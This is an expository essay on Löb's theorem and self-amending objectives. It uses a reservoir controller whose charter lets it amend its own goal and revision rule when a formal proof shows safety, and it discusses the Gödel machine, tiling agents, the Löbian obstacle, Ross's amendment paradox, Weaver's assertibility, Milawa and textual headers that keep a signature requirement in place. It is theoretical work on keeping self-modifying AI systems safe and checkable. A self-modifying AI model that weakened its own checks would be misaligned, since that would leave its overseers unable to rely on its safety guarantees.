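# Löb's theorem and self-amending objectives: can an agent endorse changes to its own revision procedure?

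## What does it mean for an agent to endorse an amendment to its own objective?

A self-amending objective is a goal together with a rule for changing the goal and, in some cases, for changing the rule itself. Many constitutions, for example, contain a clause on how to amend the document, and legislators have often used that clause to amend the clause itself. A program that can rewrite its own instructions has the same structure. After a rewrite, the program uses the new instructions both to act and to judge the next proposed change, so a mistake in one amendment can lead the agent to accept worse ones. The agent therefore has a reason to establish that an amendment is acceptable before adopting it. The strictest way to do so is to prove it, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

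An amendment can change the agent's goal, which is what it tries to bring about, or its revision rule, which is the part of the objective that determines when the agent adopts a proposed amendment. The revision rule includes a standard of proof, which consists of the formal system the agent requires for its proofs and the program that checks them. A rule amendment is any change to the revision rule, including its standard of proof.

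### A reservoir with a charter

Take a program that operates the gates of a reservoir. Its charter has two clauses:

1. Keep the water level between 2 and 8 metres.
2. Replace any clause, this one included, when a proof in T shows that the replacement never lets the water pass the 9-metre flood line.

T is a formal theory, of which more below. Engineers now propose five amendments.

- A narrows the range in clause 1 to 3–7 metres.
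- B adds a requirement to clause 2 that two of three operators sign.
- C installs a faster proof checker.
- D lets the controller accept proofs in a theory stronger than T.
- E moves the flood line in clause 2 from 9 to 10 metres.

Only A changes the goal. B adds a condition alongside the proof, C and D change the standard of proof, and E changes what must be proved. A and E both set a new figure in metres, but the figure in A governs the gates, while the one in E governs every later amendment.

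"Never" in clause 2 is ambiguous. On a narrow reading, the proof need only cover the gates as they would run under the new clause, with the rest of the charter unchanged. On a broad reading, it must cover everything that happens afterwards, including under later amendments that the new charter allows. Constitutional lawyers know that a two-step amendment can get past the narrow reading. Da Silva (2004), in *A Fossilised Constitution?*, examines the "double amendment" thesis, which the Brazilian jurist Ferreira Filho defended. Brazil's constitution forbids amendments that aim to abolish the federal form of the state, but the article containing this prohibition is not itself listed among the protected matters. Congress could therefore repeal the prohibition first and abolish the federation second. Da Silva rejects the thesis, arguing that a body with delegated power cannot dispose of the limits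 on that power. The controller has no court to apply that argument. If it adopts E, and then a new clause 1 that permits 9.5 metres, each step can look harmless under the test in force at the time, but the water ends up above the original flood line. Safety requires the broad reading, so "never" has that sense from here on.

The charter is a simplified relative of the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) described in *Gödel Machines*. The machine starts with a problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher generates candidate programs, each with an attempted proof, until it has a proof that running the candidate now yields higher utility than leaving the software as it is. The machine then runs the candidate, which may overwrite all of the software, including the proof searcher. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the candidate cannot change the clock or the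 input channel, which the hardware reserves. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the utility function. T needs similar axioms about how fast the gates open, how much water the river can bring and what the controller's code does. If the axioms about the river are wrong, even a valid proof does not guarantee protection against the real river.

The Gödel machine requires proof that a change is an improvement, whereas clause 2 requires only a proven assurance about the flood line. Because both require proof, both can reject good changes. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the Gödel machine must pass over any improvement whose value it cannot prove.

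Later work on self-modification focuses on whether a design persists because each version approves the next, a property called tiling. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes tiling as agents maintaining their properties over time. In the model from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), an agent approves the construction of agents highly similar to itself, including in their goals. A controller that adopts A or E does not stay similar in that way, so applying these results to an amended charter requires an inference that the theorems do not prove.

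### Proofs, and theories that talk about proofs

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference that are exact enough for a machine to recognise when they are used correctly. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and a theorem is the last formula in such a list. A machine can therefore decide whether any given list is a proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains. Deciding whether a formula has a proof at all is much harder, and the philosopher Peter Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing the two tests, since strong theories usually lack the second. So the controller can check any proof the engineers give it, but it has no general method for finding out that an unproved amendment can never be proved.

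T is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic has a few axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication, and the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

The dam controller needs number theory so that T can express claims about what T proves. Formulas are strings of symbols, and each string can be assigned a number. A proof is a finite list of strings, so it gets a number too, and "this number codes a proof of that formula" becomes a statement of arithmetic. Logicians write Prov(φ) for the sentence "there is a proof of φ in T" and call Prov a provability predicate. When T proves φ, T also proves Prov(φ), because a proof exists and T can verify each of its lines. When T does not prove φ, T often cannot prove that fact.

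A theory T is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a controller relying on one could find a "proof" for any amendment, including one that could lead to a flood. Soundness guarantees consistency, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that Peano arithmetic, assuming it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" therefore produces a theory that is consistent but unsound, because the new axiom is false.

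Consistency alone is thus too little for the reservoir. The controller acts on the sentence "the water never passes 9 metres", and it needs that sentence to be true whenever T proves it. For each sentence φ one can write down the corresponding statement of trust:

Prov(φ) → φ

The soundness schema for T contains, for each sentence φ, the statement "if T proves φ, then φ." Anyone who relies on T presumably believes all of these statements, but by Löb's theorem a consistent T cannot prove them all.

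### Particular, general and relative endorsement

Let Safe(a) be the statement that the water never passes 9 metres under the charter as amended by a. Clause 2 then requires the agent to adopt a when T proves Safe(a).

A particular endorsement is a proof that one specified amendment is acceptable. For amendment A it would be a proof of Safe(A), which the engineers might build from the capacity of the gates, the largest possible inflow and the new range of 3–7 metres. A general endorsement is a proof that every amendment the controller would ever adopt under its rule is acceptable:

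for every amendment a, Prov(Safe(a)) → Safe(a)

This is the soundness schema restricted to sentences about the flood line. No finite set of particular endorsements establishes it, because there are infinitely many possible amendments. The two kinds of endorsement are also less separate than their definitions suggest. Clause 2 remains in force after A, so the "never" in Safe(A) must also hold under amendments that nobody has yet proposed. That part of the proof may be harder than the part about the gates and the inflow.

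Relative endorsement is weaker. It requires only a proof that the controller would adopt nothing under the new rule that it would have refused under the old one. For B the proof takes one line, because any amendment that has a proof and two signatures has a proof. The proof for C is harder, since it must show that the fast checker passes only lists that the slow one would also pass. But this is a claim about two specific programs, and T may well be able to prove it.

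D will not normally get a relative endorsement, because a stronger theory is meant to prove things that T cannot. Strength alone is also no reason to adopt a theory. Any sentence that one theory fails to prove is provable in another, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can always take the sentence as an axiom. "This amendment is safe" could enter a theory that way. E fails more plainly, because with the line at 10 metres the controller could adopt amendments that let the water reach 9.5 metres.

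A relative endorsement guarantees only that the new rule is safe if the old one was. It doesn't require a proof that the old rule was safe. Logicians use guarantees of the same form. When they can translate every theorem of one theory into a theorem of a second, they know that the first is consistent if the second is, even if they haven't settled whether the second is consistent.

The relative test has two problems. First, a rule under which the controller refuses every amendment passes it against any predecessor, even when silt has built up behind the dam and the old range is no longer sensible. Second, clause 2 requires a proof of Safe(B) rather than a relative endorsement, and the one-line argument about signatures does not supply that proof. The engineers could have written the relative standard into the charter, but that would be a different revision rule.

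### Ross's puzzle about amendment clauses

Jurists debated rules that change themselves well before computer scientists did. In 1969 the Danish logician and jurist Alf Ross asked whether article 88 of the Danish constitution, which sets the procedure for amending the constitution, could be used to amend itself. *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law* (Ratti 2019) gives the argument in three steps. The constitution may be changed by procedure Q, and only by Q. Parliament has used Q to pass a new clause, which prescribes procedure R. Therefore the constitution may be changed by R, and only by R. This conclusion contradicts the first premise, and a deduction from consistent premises to a conclusion that contradicts one of them is invalid. Ross concluded that the new clause could not derive its validity from the old one. He also compared the case to a father who tells his son to stop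 obeying him. In da Silva's retelling, a son who goes his own way because his father told him to is still following orders, and a new order could end his independence.

The obvious reply is that the two clauses are never in force together or, as the legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin put it, that they belong to different momentary constitutions. Ratti objects that this assumes what it has to show, that the new clause replaces the old one rather than joining it. Suber, in *Self-Application*, replies on Ross's behalf that separation in time stops two conflicting laws from binding people at once, but the deduction that is supposed to transfer authority from one to the other still contains a contradiction. Ross himself avoided the contradiction by positing an unwritten basic norm above the constitution that nobody can amend. Under this norm, people must obey the authority that article 88 sets up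 until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on for ever. Da Silva finds no more reason to believe in this norm than in countless others one could invent, and cites Norbert Hoerster's objection that after the clause had changed a hundred times, people would care only about whether their community accepts the current one.

Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, accepts Ross's contradiction but denies that it matters to law. Ross had assumed what Suber calls the inference model, on which a new rule is valid only if it can be validly deduced from existing law. Applied strictly, that model would make no law valid, because every law would need an infinite chain of earlier laws behind it. Suber prefers the acceptance model, which he takes from H. L. A. Hart and on which a rule is law because the people it governs accept it and officials use it. In *The Inference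 and Acceptance Models of Legal Change* he compares a constitution with a contract. The parties can replace even a clause that forbids revocation, because the new clause gets its authority from their agreement and not from the old wording. By his count, 47 of the 50 American states have amended their amendment clauses, and no court has struck down such a change. That is strong evidence that lawyers can accept self-amendment, but it doesn't resolve the logical contradiction. Da Silva accepts that courts may apply a new amendment clause but still holds that it starts a new legal order.

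Ross's contradiction does not seem to arise for the controller. When the controller adopts B, the old program checks a proof, writes the new clause and hands over control. The proof concludes Safe(B), not that the new clause alone is valid. Safe(B) is a statement about water, and nothing in it contradicts the old clause 2. The controller needs Safe(B) to be true, whereas a properly adopted amendment clause can be disastrous and still be valid law.

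Suber's remedy does not transfer directly, for the same reason. Acceptance can settle whether a clause is law, but the operators' acceptance does not affect how high the river rises. An agent might still follow its rule without a safety proof, much as citizens follow a constitution, but that needs a separate defence. Suber's warning about the "authorization fallacy" does carry over. *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* uses this term for the belief that a rule cannot conflict with a change that it expressly permits. The words "this one included" in clause 2 permit the controller to amend clause 2, but they do not help prove that it can do so safely. That proof requires reasoning in T about what a controller relying on T will later do.

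## What does Löb's theorem forbid, and how does it reach a revision rule?

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about sentences equivalent to "T proves this sentence". Gödel had dealt with the opposite case, a sentence equivalent to "T does not prove this sentence", and had shown that a consistent T indeed does not prove it. Henkin's sentences are harder to judge, because no obvious contradiction follows whether they are true or false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Martin Löb answered the question three years later by proving something more general:

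If T proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ.

Here φ can be any sentence in the language of T. The converse also holds, since T can prove any implication whose conclusion it has proved. So T proves the statement of trust "if T proves φ, then φ" exactly when φ is one of its theorems. A controller that used such a statement would only reach conclusions it could have reached without it.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes what T proves from what people believe about T. The reservoir engineers may be right that every theorem of T is true, even though T cannot prove this.

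### The proof, line by line

The proof uses three facts about Prov, which logicians call the Löb conditions. For any sentences P and Q:

- **I.** If T proves P, then T proves Prov(P), because T can check the proof.
- **II.** T proves Prov(P → Q) → (Prov(P) → Prov(Q)). Put a proof of P → Q next to a proof of P, add one line, and the result is a proof of Q.
- **III.** T proves Prov(P) → Prov(Prov(P)). This is condition I again, but now as a theorem of T.

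The proof also needs a self-referential sentence. By Gödel's diagonal lemma, for any property of sentences that T can express, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property. Take the property "if T proves it, then φ". The lemma gives a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ (Prov(L) → φ)

Now suppose that T proves Prov(φ) → φ. Then T proves every line below.

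1. L → (Prov(L) → φ). This is one half of the equivalence for L.
2. Prov(L → (Prov(L) → φ)). T has just proved line 1, so by condition I it proves that line 1 has a proof.
3. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → φ). By condition II, a proof of L would combine with the proof of line 1 to give a proof of "if T proves L, then φ".
4. Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(φ)). By condition II once more, adding a proof of Prov(L) would give a proof of φ.
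5. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)). This is condition III, and it supplies what line 4 still lacked.
6. Prov(L) → Prov(φ). If L has a proof, so does φ.
7. Prov(φ) → φ. This is the assumption.
8. Prov(L) → φ. Lines 6 and 7 together give this.
9. L. Line 8 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
10. Prov(L). T has just proved L, so condition I applies.
11. φ. Lines 8 and 10 together give φ.

Only line 7 uses the assumption. The first six lines hold for any φ, true or false, so if T proves the statement of trust for φ, it also proves φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) blocks the argument by giving up one of the three Löb conditions for agents that do not always know whether they know something, but ordinary provability in T satisfies all three.

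Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let φ be 0 = 1. T proves that 0 and 1 differ, so "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. If T proves this, then by Löb's theorem T also proves 0 = 1. So if T is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

### Why T has no general endorsement

Suppose T had a general endorsement of clause 2. Then T would prove Prov(Safe(a)) → Safe(a) for each amendment a and so, by Löb's theorem, would also prove Safe(a). Let amendment Z replace the whole charter with an order to keep the gates shut. T would prove Safe(Z), and the controller would adopt Z. But T also contains enough about the river to prove that shut gates lead to a flood, and therefore that Z is unsafe, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent theory that can prove even one amendment unsafe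 therefore has no general endorsement of its own verdicts.

As a harmless exception, T could prove the general endorsement if the dam had a concrete spillway at 8.5 metres, large enough for any inflow, that no charter could affect. T could then prove Safe(a) for every a, which implies the endorsement, but clause 2 would no longer be needed to keep the water down.

Löb's theorem can also yield unexpected proofs. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it may seem that each would wait forever for the other. Peano arithmetic can prove that if there is a proof that both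 cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. This is the implication Prov(φ) → φ, where φ is "both FairBots cooperate". Löb's theorem then supplies a proof of φ, which both programs find.

The implication holds for the FairBots because a proof would cause them to do what it proves, whereas a proof that a dam is safe has no effect on the dam. Careless wording could still give a charter the same structure as the FairBots. Suppose the engineers defined an amendment as "acceptable" if it is safe or if T proves it acceptable, so that proofs would count as good grounds. T could then prove, from the definition alone, that any provably acceptable amendment is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, it would prove every amendment acceptable, including Z.

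### A parent that builds a prover

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modification. In their construction, a parent agent takes an action only after proving that the action achieves its goal. One of its possible actions is to build an offspring that works under the same restriction. An agent that rewrites its own code is in the same position, with the rewritten program as the offspring. Suppose the parent has inspected the offspring's design and proved this:

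for every action b, if the offspring takes b, then T proves that b achieves the goal.

Before it may build the offspring, it has to prove this:

for every action b, if the offspring takes b, then b achieves the goal.

The second statement lacks the words "T proves that". To remove them, the parent must infer φ from Prov(φ), where φ is "b achieves the goal" and b is an action the parent has not examined. T cannot justify that inference for every b unless it already proves that every b achieves the goal.

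The parent could avoid the step if it knew which actions the offspring would take, since it could then prove that each one achieves the goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule this out with their Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, which says that the parent should reason about its successor without predicting the successor's specific actions. The parent may verify that the offspring's motors move only when the offspring has a valid proof, but it may not simulate the offspring to find out its moves. The principle holds because the point of building a successor is to have it choose better actions than the parent could. Similarly, a chess programmer who could foresee every move of the program would play as well as the program does. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, therefore look for ways to reason reliably about future versions that may be far more intelligent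 than the current one.

Even the much weaker requirement that the parent prove the offspring's theory consistent causes trouble. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the parent must prove at least this, since an inconsistent theory would justify any action. If the offspring uses the parent's own theory, Gödel's second theorem already rules out that proof. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the Löbian obstacle as making it impossible to consistently trust reasoning systems more powerful than oneself, but a parent has this difficulty even with an exact copy of itself.

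### The charter under amendment A

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theorem is about agents that share a goal. Extending it to a charter whose goal changes requires a further inference, but a short one, because the controller after an amendment is a successor that acts on proofs.

Amendment A, the narrower range, does not change clause 2. The engineers can prove that the water stays below 9 metres while the new range is in force, but Safe(A) also covers the time after further amendments. All T can prove about that time is that the controller will adopt an amendment b only if T proves Safe(b). To conclude that the water will be safe under b, T would again need the general endorsement, the step from Prov(Safe(b)) to Safe(b) for amendments that nobody has written yet.

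No cleverer proof of Safe(A) can avoid this step if "never" covers whatever the engineers may submit. It should, since T has no axioms that limit them. Suppose T proved Safe(A). If T also proved Safe(Z), the engineers could submit Z with its proof, and the controller would shut the gates and cause a flood. This reasoning about the controller's code can be formalized in T, so T would prove that it has no proof of Safe(Z). An inconsistent theory proves everything, so T would also prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

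So the controller must refuse A, even though A only makes the operating range more cautious. The problem lies in clause 2, which A leaves unchanged, and not in the new figures.

If the controller refuses A, it keeps a charter that it cannot prove safe either. Let N be an "amendment" that restates the present charter word for word. Safe(N) implies the consistency of T by the same argument, so T cannot prove Safe(N). The engineers adopted the original charter without such a proof, and clause 2 requires one only for changes. Instead of a proof of safety, the controller could ask for a relative endorsement.

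### Amendments that T can still approve

The controller can still endorse a particular amendment if the amendment's consequences do not depend on proofs the controller has yet to encounter. Suppose amendment F sets the range to 3–7 metres and deletes clause 2. No further amendments are possible after F, so Safe(F) is a claim about gates, inflow and a fixed program, and T may well prove it. Clause 2 therefore lets the controller adopt the new range only if it also gives up or severely limits further amendment.

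Some revision can still be allowed. The engineers could replace clause 2 with a list of ten ranges and let the operators switch among them each year. If T proves that the water stays below 9 metres under any sequence of those ranges, the controller can adopt the list. It could also require a new proof in T before each switch. The safety result would not depend on the soundness of that new proof, because T has already proved that every permitted switch is safe.

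The Löbian obstacle applies when a successor will act on proofs whose conclusions the present agent has not established. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes it too broadly, as forbidding full certification of a structural successor, and accepts approximate trust over a bounded horizon instead. F is a counterexample, because the controller after F is a successor with different code, and T can certify it completely.

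### Three layers of soundness

An agent can vouch for a theory weaker than its own. Let T(0) be T, and let T(1) be T(0) plus the axioms that whatever T(0) proves is true, including whatever it proves about any amendment. T(2) adds the same axioms about T(1), and T(3) adds them about T(2). If T is sound, so are all of these theories, since each adds only true axioms.

Suppose clause 2 had required proofs in T(3) from the beginning. The engineers propose an amendment that narrows the range to 3–7 metres and lowers the standard of proof to T(2). Any later amendment would then need a T(2) proof of its safety, and the axioms of T(3) imply that whatever T(2) proves is true. T(3) therefore proves the proposed amendment safe, and the controller adopts it. The same reasoning works for the next change, with the index of each theory one lower.

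| Charter in force | Standard of proof | Rules it can approve next |
|---|---|---|
| Original | T(3) | those that rely on T(2), T(1) or T(0) |
| After one amendment | T(2) | those that rely on T(1) or T(0) |
| After two amendments | T(1) | those that rely on T(0) |
| After three amendments | T(0) | none that rely on further proofs in T(0) |

Three layers thus allow three successive rules, each one layer weaker than the one before. After that, the controller can still adopt something like F, which closes the charter. Under this scheme the engineers cannot amend the goal without changing the revision rule, because every change to the range also uses up a layer. Later controllers can also prove less. For example, T(1) proves that T(0) is consistent, which T(0) does not prove.

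A controller that starts with a million layers gets a million steps. Logicians can also count layers with ordinals, which continue past the finite numbers. T(ω), where ω is the first infinite ordinal, contains the axioms of T(n) for every finite n. For any finite n, a controller that uses T(ω) can approve a rule that relies on T(n), but it must fix n when it adopts the rule, and the chain ends at most n steps later. It must fix n because vouching for all the T(n) at once would amount to vouching for T(ω) itself. Any proof in T(ω) is finite and uses axioms from only finitely many layers, so it is already a proof in some T(n).

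Starting from a larger ordinal delays the end but doesn't prevent it. From ω·2, the first ordinal after ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, the controller could step down to ω + 5, take five steps to ω, drop to 1,000 and then count down to 0, making 1,007 amendments in all. Every such descent is finite because any non-empty collection of ordinals has a least member, and the ordinals in an endless descent would have none. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built endless chains in which no agent falls below a fixed strength, but they needed much stranger theories.

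### Weaver's licensed machine

An agent that acts only on proofs meets the same limit even when it builds no successor that acts. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) responds to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff and adapts several of their cases. Weaver imagines a machine that may perform an action once it has verified a sentence φ. The machine builds an assistant to search for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved φ. The machine now knows that φ is provable, but it may act only once it has verified φ itself. It must fetch the proof and check every line, although it can predict the outcome of the check. The machine can also get stuck without an assistant, if it has a short proof that a proof of φ exists but the proof of φ is astronomically long.

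Weaver's simple remedy for these cases is to let Prov(φ) license whatever φ licenses. The remedy fails when the licence depends on a statement about all numbers. Suppose T proves, for each year n, that the water stays below 9 metres in year n. T may also prove that it can prove this for every n, yet not prove that the water stays below 9 metres in every year. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some theory is free of this gap, and Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the relevant kind is. For any number g, T proves the statement "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If the statement is true, T can prove it by a finite check. If it is false, T is inconsistent and proves everything. This argument can be carried out within T, so T proves that it can prove the statement for every g. If T could then conclude that the statement holds for every g, it would have proved its own consistency.

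The philosophy of mathematics already had a version of this puzzle. *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* considers a reasoner who sees that he would accept a proof of each statement in some set but cannot accept them all, and says it is difficult to imagine plausible beliefs that would leave him in this position. Weaver's argument implies that a machine confined to the theorems of a consistent theory T is in the same position.

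Weaver's fuller remedy replaces truth with assertibility, the property a sentence has when there is a perfect rational justification for it. He adds a predicate for assertibility to the theory, with axioms that allow inference from a sentence to its assertibility but not the reverse. A general rule for the reverse inference would require assuming that all justifications are correct, including those that use the rule itself. The enlarged theory proves that all its theorems are assertible. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the theory cannot infer from this that the theorems are true. He then lets the machine act whenever it proves that the licensing sentence is assertible, which handles all the cases above.

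The drawback is that the machine may act without ever proving that the water will stay below 9 metres, only that this is assertible. Weaver shows that if the original theory is sound, the enlarged one never proves a false sentence of arithmetic assertible. Consistency is not enough. If the original theory is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the machine is then permitted to take any action. So the arrangement's safety depends on the original theory being sound, which the machine still cannot prove.

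Delegation is even harder, because the machine must endorse in advance every judgement its successor might make. Weaver observes that it cannot even affirm that its own reasoning before the modification is sound. He offers his own endless chain of agents, though he calls the reasoning behind it nonstandard. He also suggests letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first need only consider one reported proof at a time. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. For instance, the reservoir engineers could let the controller replace its proof searcher freely while the old checker examines whatever the new searcher finds. A bad searcher would then miss proofs but could not get an invalid one accepted. This does not help with Amendment A, because that amendment changes how the gates move and leaves the controller free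 to adopt further amendments.

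## Is amending the revision rule harder than amending anything else?

Amending the revision rule is not always harder than amending the goal. Amendment A changes the goal only by narrowing the operating range, yet the controller must refuse it. Amendments B, C and D all change the revision rule (clause 2), but T can prove very different things about them. The difficulty depends on whether the new rule would let the controller act on evidence that it would have rejected before.

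To compare the two rules fairly, we must apply them to the same proposals. So let each proposal be the complete text of the next charter, submitted with evidence that may be a proof, signatures or both. A relative endorsement must then show that any text and evidence that suffice under the new rule also sufficed under the old one.

### Amendment B: two signatures

The one-line argument for B, that a proof with two signatures is still a proof, covers only the next amendment. The text adopted next may contain a different clause 2, so induction is needed to show that any text that can come into force k amendments after B could also have come into force k amendments after the original charter. The one-line argument proves the case k = 1. If the claim holds for k, the same text, with the same clause 2, can be in force in both cases. The controller would then make the same decision about the next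 proposal, so the claim holds for k + 1.

The gates also run identically in both cases until the next amendment, because B leaves clause 1 alone. Any water level that could occur after B could therefore have occurred under the original charter, if the engineers had held back their next proposal until two operators had signed it. T can formalise this argument, so it proves

Safe(N) → Safe(B)

where N restates the present charter. T cannot prove Safe(N), so this does not give the controller the proof of Safe(B) that clause 2 requires. No other proof is available if the operators might sign anything, since an inconsistent T would supply a proof for Z, the order to keep the gates shut, and two operators could sign it. The engineers could add an axiom to T that operators never sign an unsafe charter. T would then prove Safe(B) easily, but the proof would be only as good as the operators' judgement.

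### Why Löb's theorem does not block the comparison

Write New(φ) for "the controller would accept φ as proved under the new rule". A relative endorsement requires

New(φ) → Prov(φ)

whereas Löb's theorem is about Prov(φ) → φ. The comparison has a claim about acceptance on the left and a claim about provability on the right, and T never has to conclude φ itself. If the two rules are the same, the statement reduces to Prov(φ) → Prov(φ), which T proves for every φ, true or false.

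For the same reason, the comparison does not establish safety. Inferring Safe(c) from Prov(Safe(c)) for a charter c that nobody has written yet still requires the soundness schema.

Dropping that last step would let the controller act on the knowledge that a proof exists. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a criterion of this kind, which requires only that a conclusion be provably provable, and it fails. Suppose T includes the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Since T contains Peano arithmetic, it proves its own inconsistency, and so proves that every sentence is provable in T. In particular, it proves Prov(Safe(Z)). T can still be consistent, and if it is, it has no proof of Safe(Z), because it also proves that shut gates cause a flood. The controller would therefore shut the gates under the weaker criterion, although the original clause 2 would never allow it to adopt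 Z.

Even if T is sound, the criterion fails over several generations. If a successor acts once it has proved that a proof exists, the present agent can say only that the successor's conclusions are provably provably provable. Removing one layer would require T to prove Prov(Prov(φ)) → Prov(φ). By Löb's theorem, applied to Prov(φ), T proves this implication only if it proves Prov(φ).

### Amendment C: a faster checker

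Suppose the fast checker reads the same lists of formulas as the slow one. If it passed some list that the slow one rejects, T could prove this with a proof that records each step of both programs on that list. A consistent T therefore cannot prove the relative endorsement if it is false. This is an advantage over Safe(c), which a consistent but unsound T might prove even if it is false.

A checker may also gain speed by accepting abbreviated proofs that the slow checker cannot read. T must then prove that a full-length proof exists whenever the new checker accepts an abbreviated one. This has the same weakness as the provably provable criterion: with the false axiom above, T falsely proves that every sentence has a full-length proof, so it would endorse even a checker that accepts an empty proof of any sentence. The engineers can avoid this by supplying a program that expands each abbreviated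 proof into a full one within a known time limit. The claim T must prove is then again about finite computations, so T's consistency is enough to ensure that the claim is true if T proves it.

In *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, Davis (2009) carried out a series of such replacements in a working program called Milawa, which has eleven proof checkers. Level 1 accepts only the most primitive steps and is simple enough for people to verify by reading it. Each higher level accepts new kinds of steps, which makes proofs shorter. Level 2 adds propositional rules, Level 10 adds conditional rewriting, and Level 11 resembles a simplified version of the theorem prover ACL2. The key property, which Davis calls fidelity, is that whenever Level n accepts a proof of φ, a Level 1 proof of φ exists. This is a relative endorsement with Level 1 as the old rule.

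Davis did not want to rely on Level 11 to verify itself, which he compares to asking someone "Do you ever lie?" He used it, without trusting it, to find a fidelity proof for every level. A program then translated these proofs so that each level could check the proof for the next, starting with Level 1. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how Milawa repeats this sequence of checks when it starts. At each stage, the current checker verifies its replacement before the kernel, the small trusted core of the program, installs it.

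Milawa replaces its checker ten times without weakening its logic, because the proof in Level 1 has to show only that Level 1 could prove everything Level 2 accepts. But in the scheme with T(3), every amendment uses up a layer, because T(3) has to prove that the theorems of T(2) are true.

The full Level 1 proofs may be far too long to write out. In *Milawa*, an abstract for a talk on Davis's work, Moore points out that Milawa does not have to generate them, because Davis proved that they exist. Users therefore have to trust Level 1's logic about which proofs exist. Davis and Myreen later justified that trust using a separate theorem prover, HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's 1,700 lines of Lisp implement it correctly, and that a purpose-built runtime executes those lines correctly on a model of the processor. By Gödel's second theorem, Milawa's logic cannot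 prove its own soundness if it is consistent. Users must now trust HOL4 instead, along with the physical processor and a 200-line C program that nobody has verified.

### Amendment D: a stronger theory

Suppose the stronger theory in D is T(1), one layer above T. T(1) can prove that rules relying on T are safe, so it proves Safe(N). Under D the controller could then adopt N, which it must refuse under the original clause. The relative endorsement of D is therefore false, and T does not prove it if T is sound.

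But N is only a copy of the charter the engineers already trust. The relative test rejects D for allowing any new conclusion, even a true and harmless one. Reasoning within T, the controller has no general way to tell whether a stronger theory's new theorems are true.

D can pass if the new theory is a conservative extension of T, meaning that it adds vocabulary but proves no sentence in the old vocabulary that T did not already prove. For example, the engineers might add the word "surcharge", defined as the depth of water above 8 metres. Replacing the word with its definition turns any proof that uses it into a proof in T, and T can prove that this always works. Another example is ACA₀, which describes sets of numbers as well as numbers. It proves exactly the same sentences of arithmetic as Peano arithmetic, though some of its proofs are vastly shorter. Amendment D then has the same effect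 as C, since the controller reaches the same verdicts with less work. For the charter, it is enough that the new theory proves no new sentence of the form Safe(c).

### Properties that survive every amendment

The engineers could write the relative standard into the charter. The controller would adopt a new text if T proves both that the water stays below 9 metres while the new clause 1 is in force and that the new clause 2 permits no adoption on evidence that the original would have rejected. A, B and C can all pass this test. If T is sound, the water stays below the flood line permanently, because a true theorem about the gates supports every range the controller ever uses.

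T cannot prove in advance that every future clause 2 will be no more permissive than the original, though it can confirm this for the current clause 2 after any particular series of amendments. Suppose T could prove the general claim. Consider a clause, called All, under which the controller adopts every proposal, even one without evidence. T proves that All is more permissive than the original. If T also proved that All is no more permissive, the engineers could submit All with that proof and the controller would adopt it. But the general claim rules out adopting All, so T could conclude that it has no such proof and is therefore consistent, which contradicts Gödel's second theorem. This is an inference from Gödel's theorem to charters, but it requires only the steps given here. The problem arises because future decisions would again depend on proofs in T.

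A controller can avoid this problem by checking the property directly instead of checking a proof of it. Suppose clause 2 begins with a block of code, called the header, that the hardware always runs first. The header rejects a proposal unless it has two valid signatures and the new charter begins with the same header, character for character. T can then prove by induction that two signatures will always be necessary. The original charter has the header. While a charter with the header is in force, the controller can adopt only a charter that also has the header, and only with two signatures. The argument never uses the inference from "T proves that the new rule requires two signatures" to "the new rule requires two signatures", because the controller checks the new header by comparing text.

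The header has to compare texts because it cannot reliably check behaviour. By Rice's theorem, if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses this to show that no program can decide in general whether a self-modification is an improvement. A textual check can still allow some changes. For example, the header might read the required number of signatures from the charter and accept any replacement in which that number is the same or higher. T would then prove that the number never falls below two, although operators could raise it to three.

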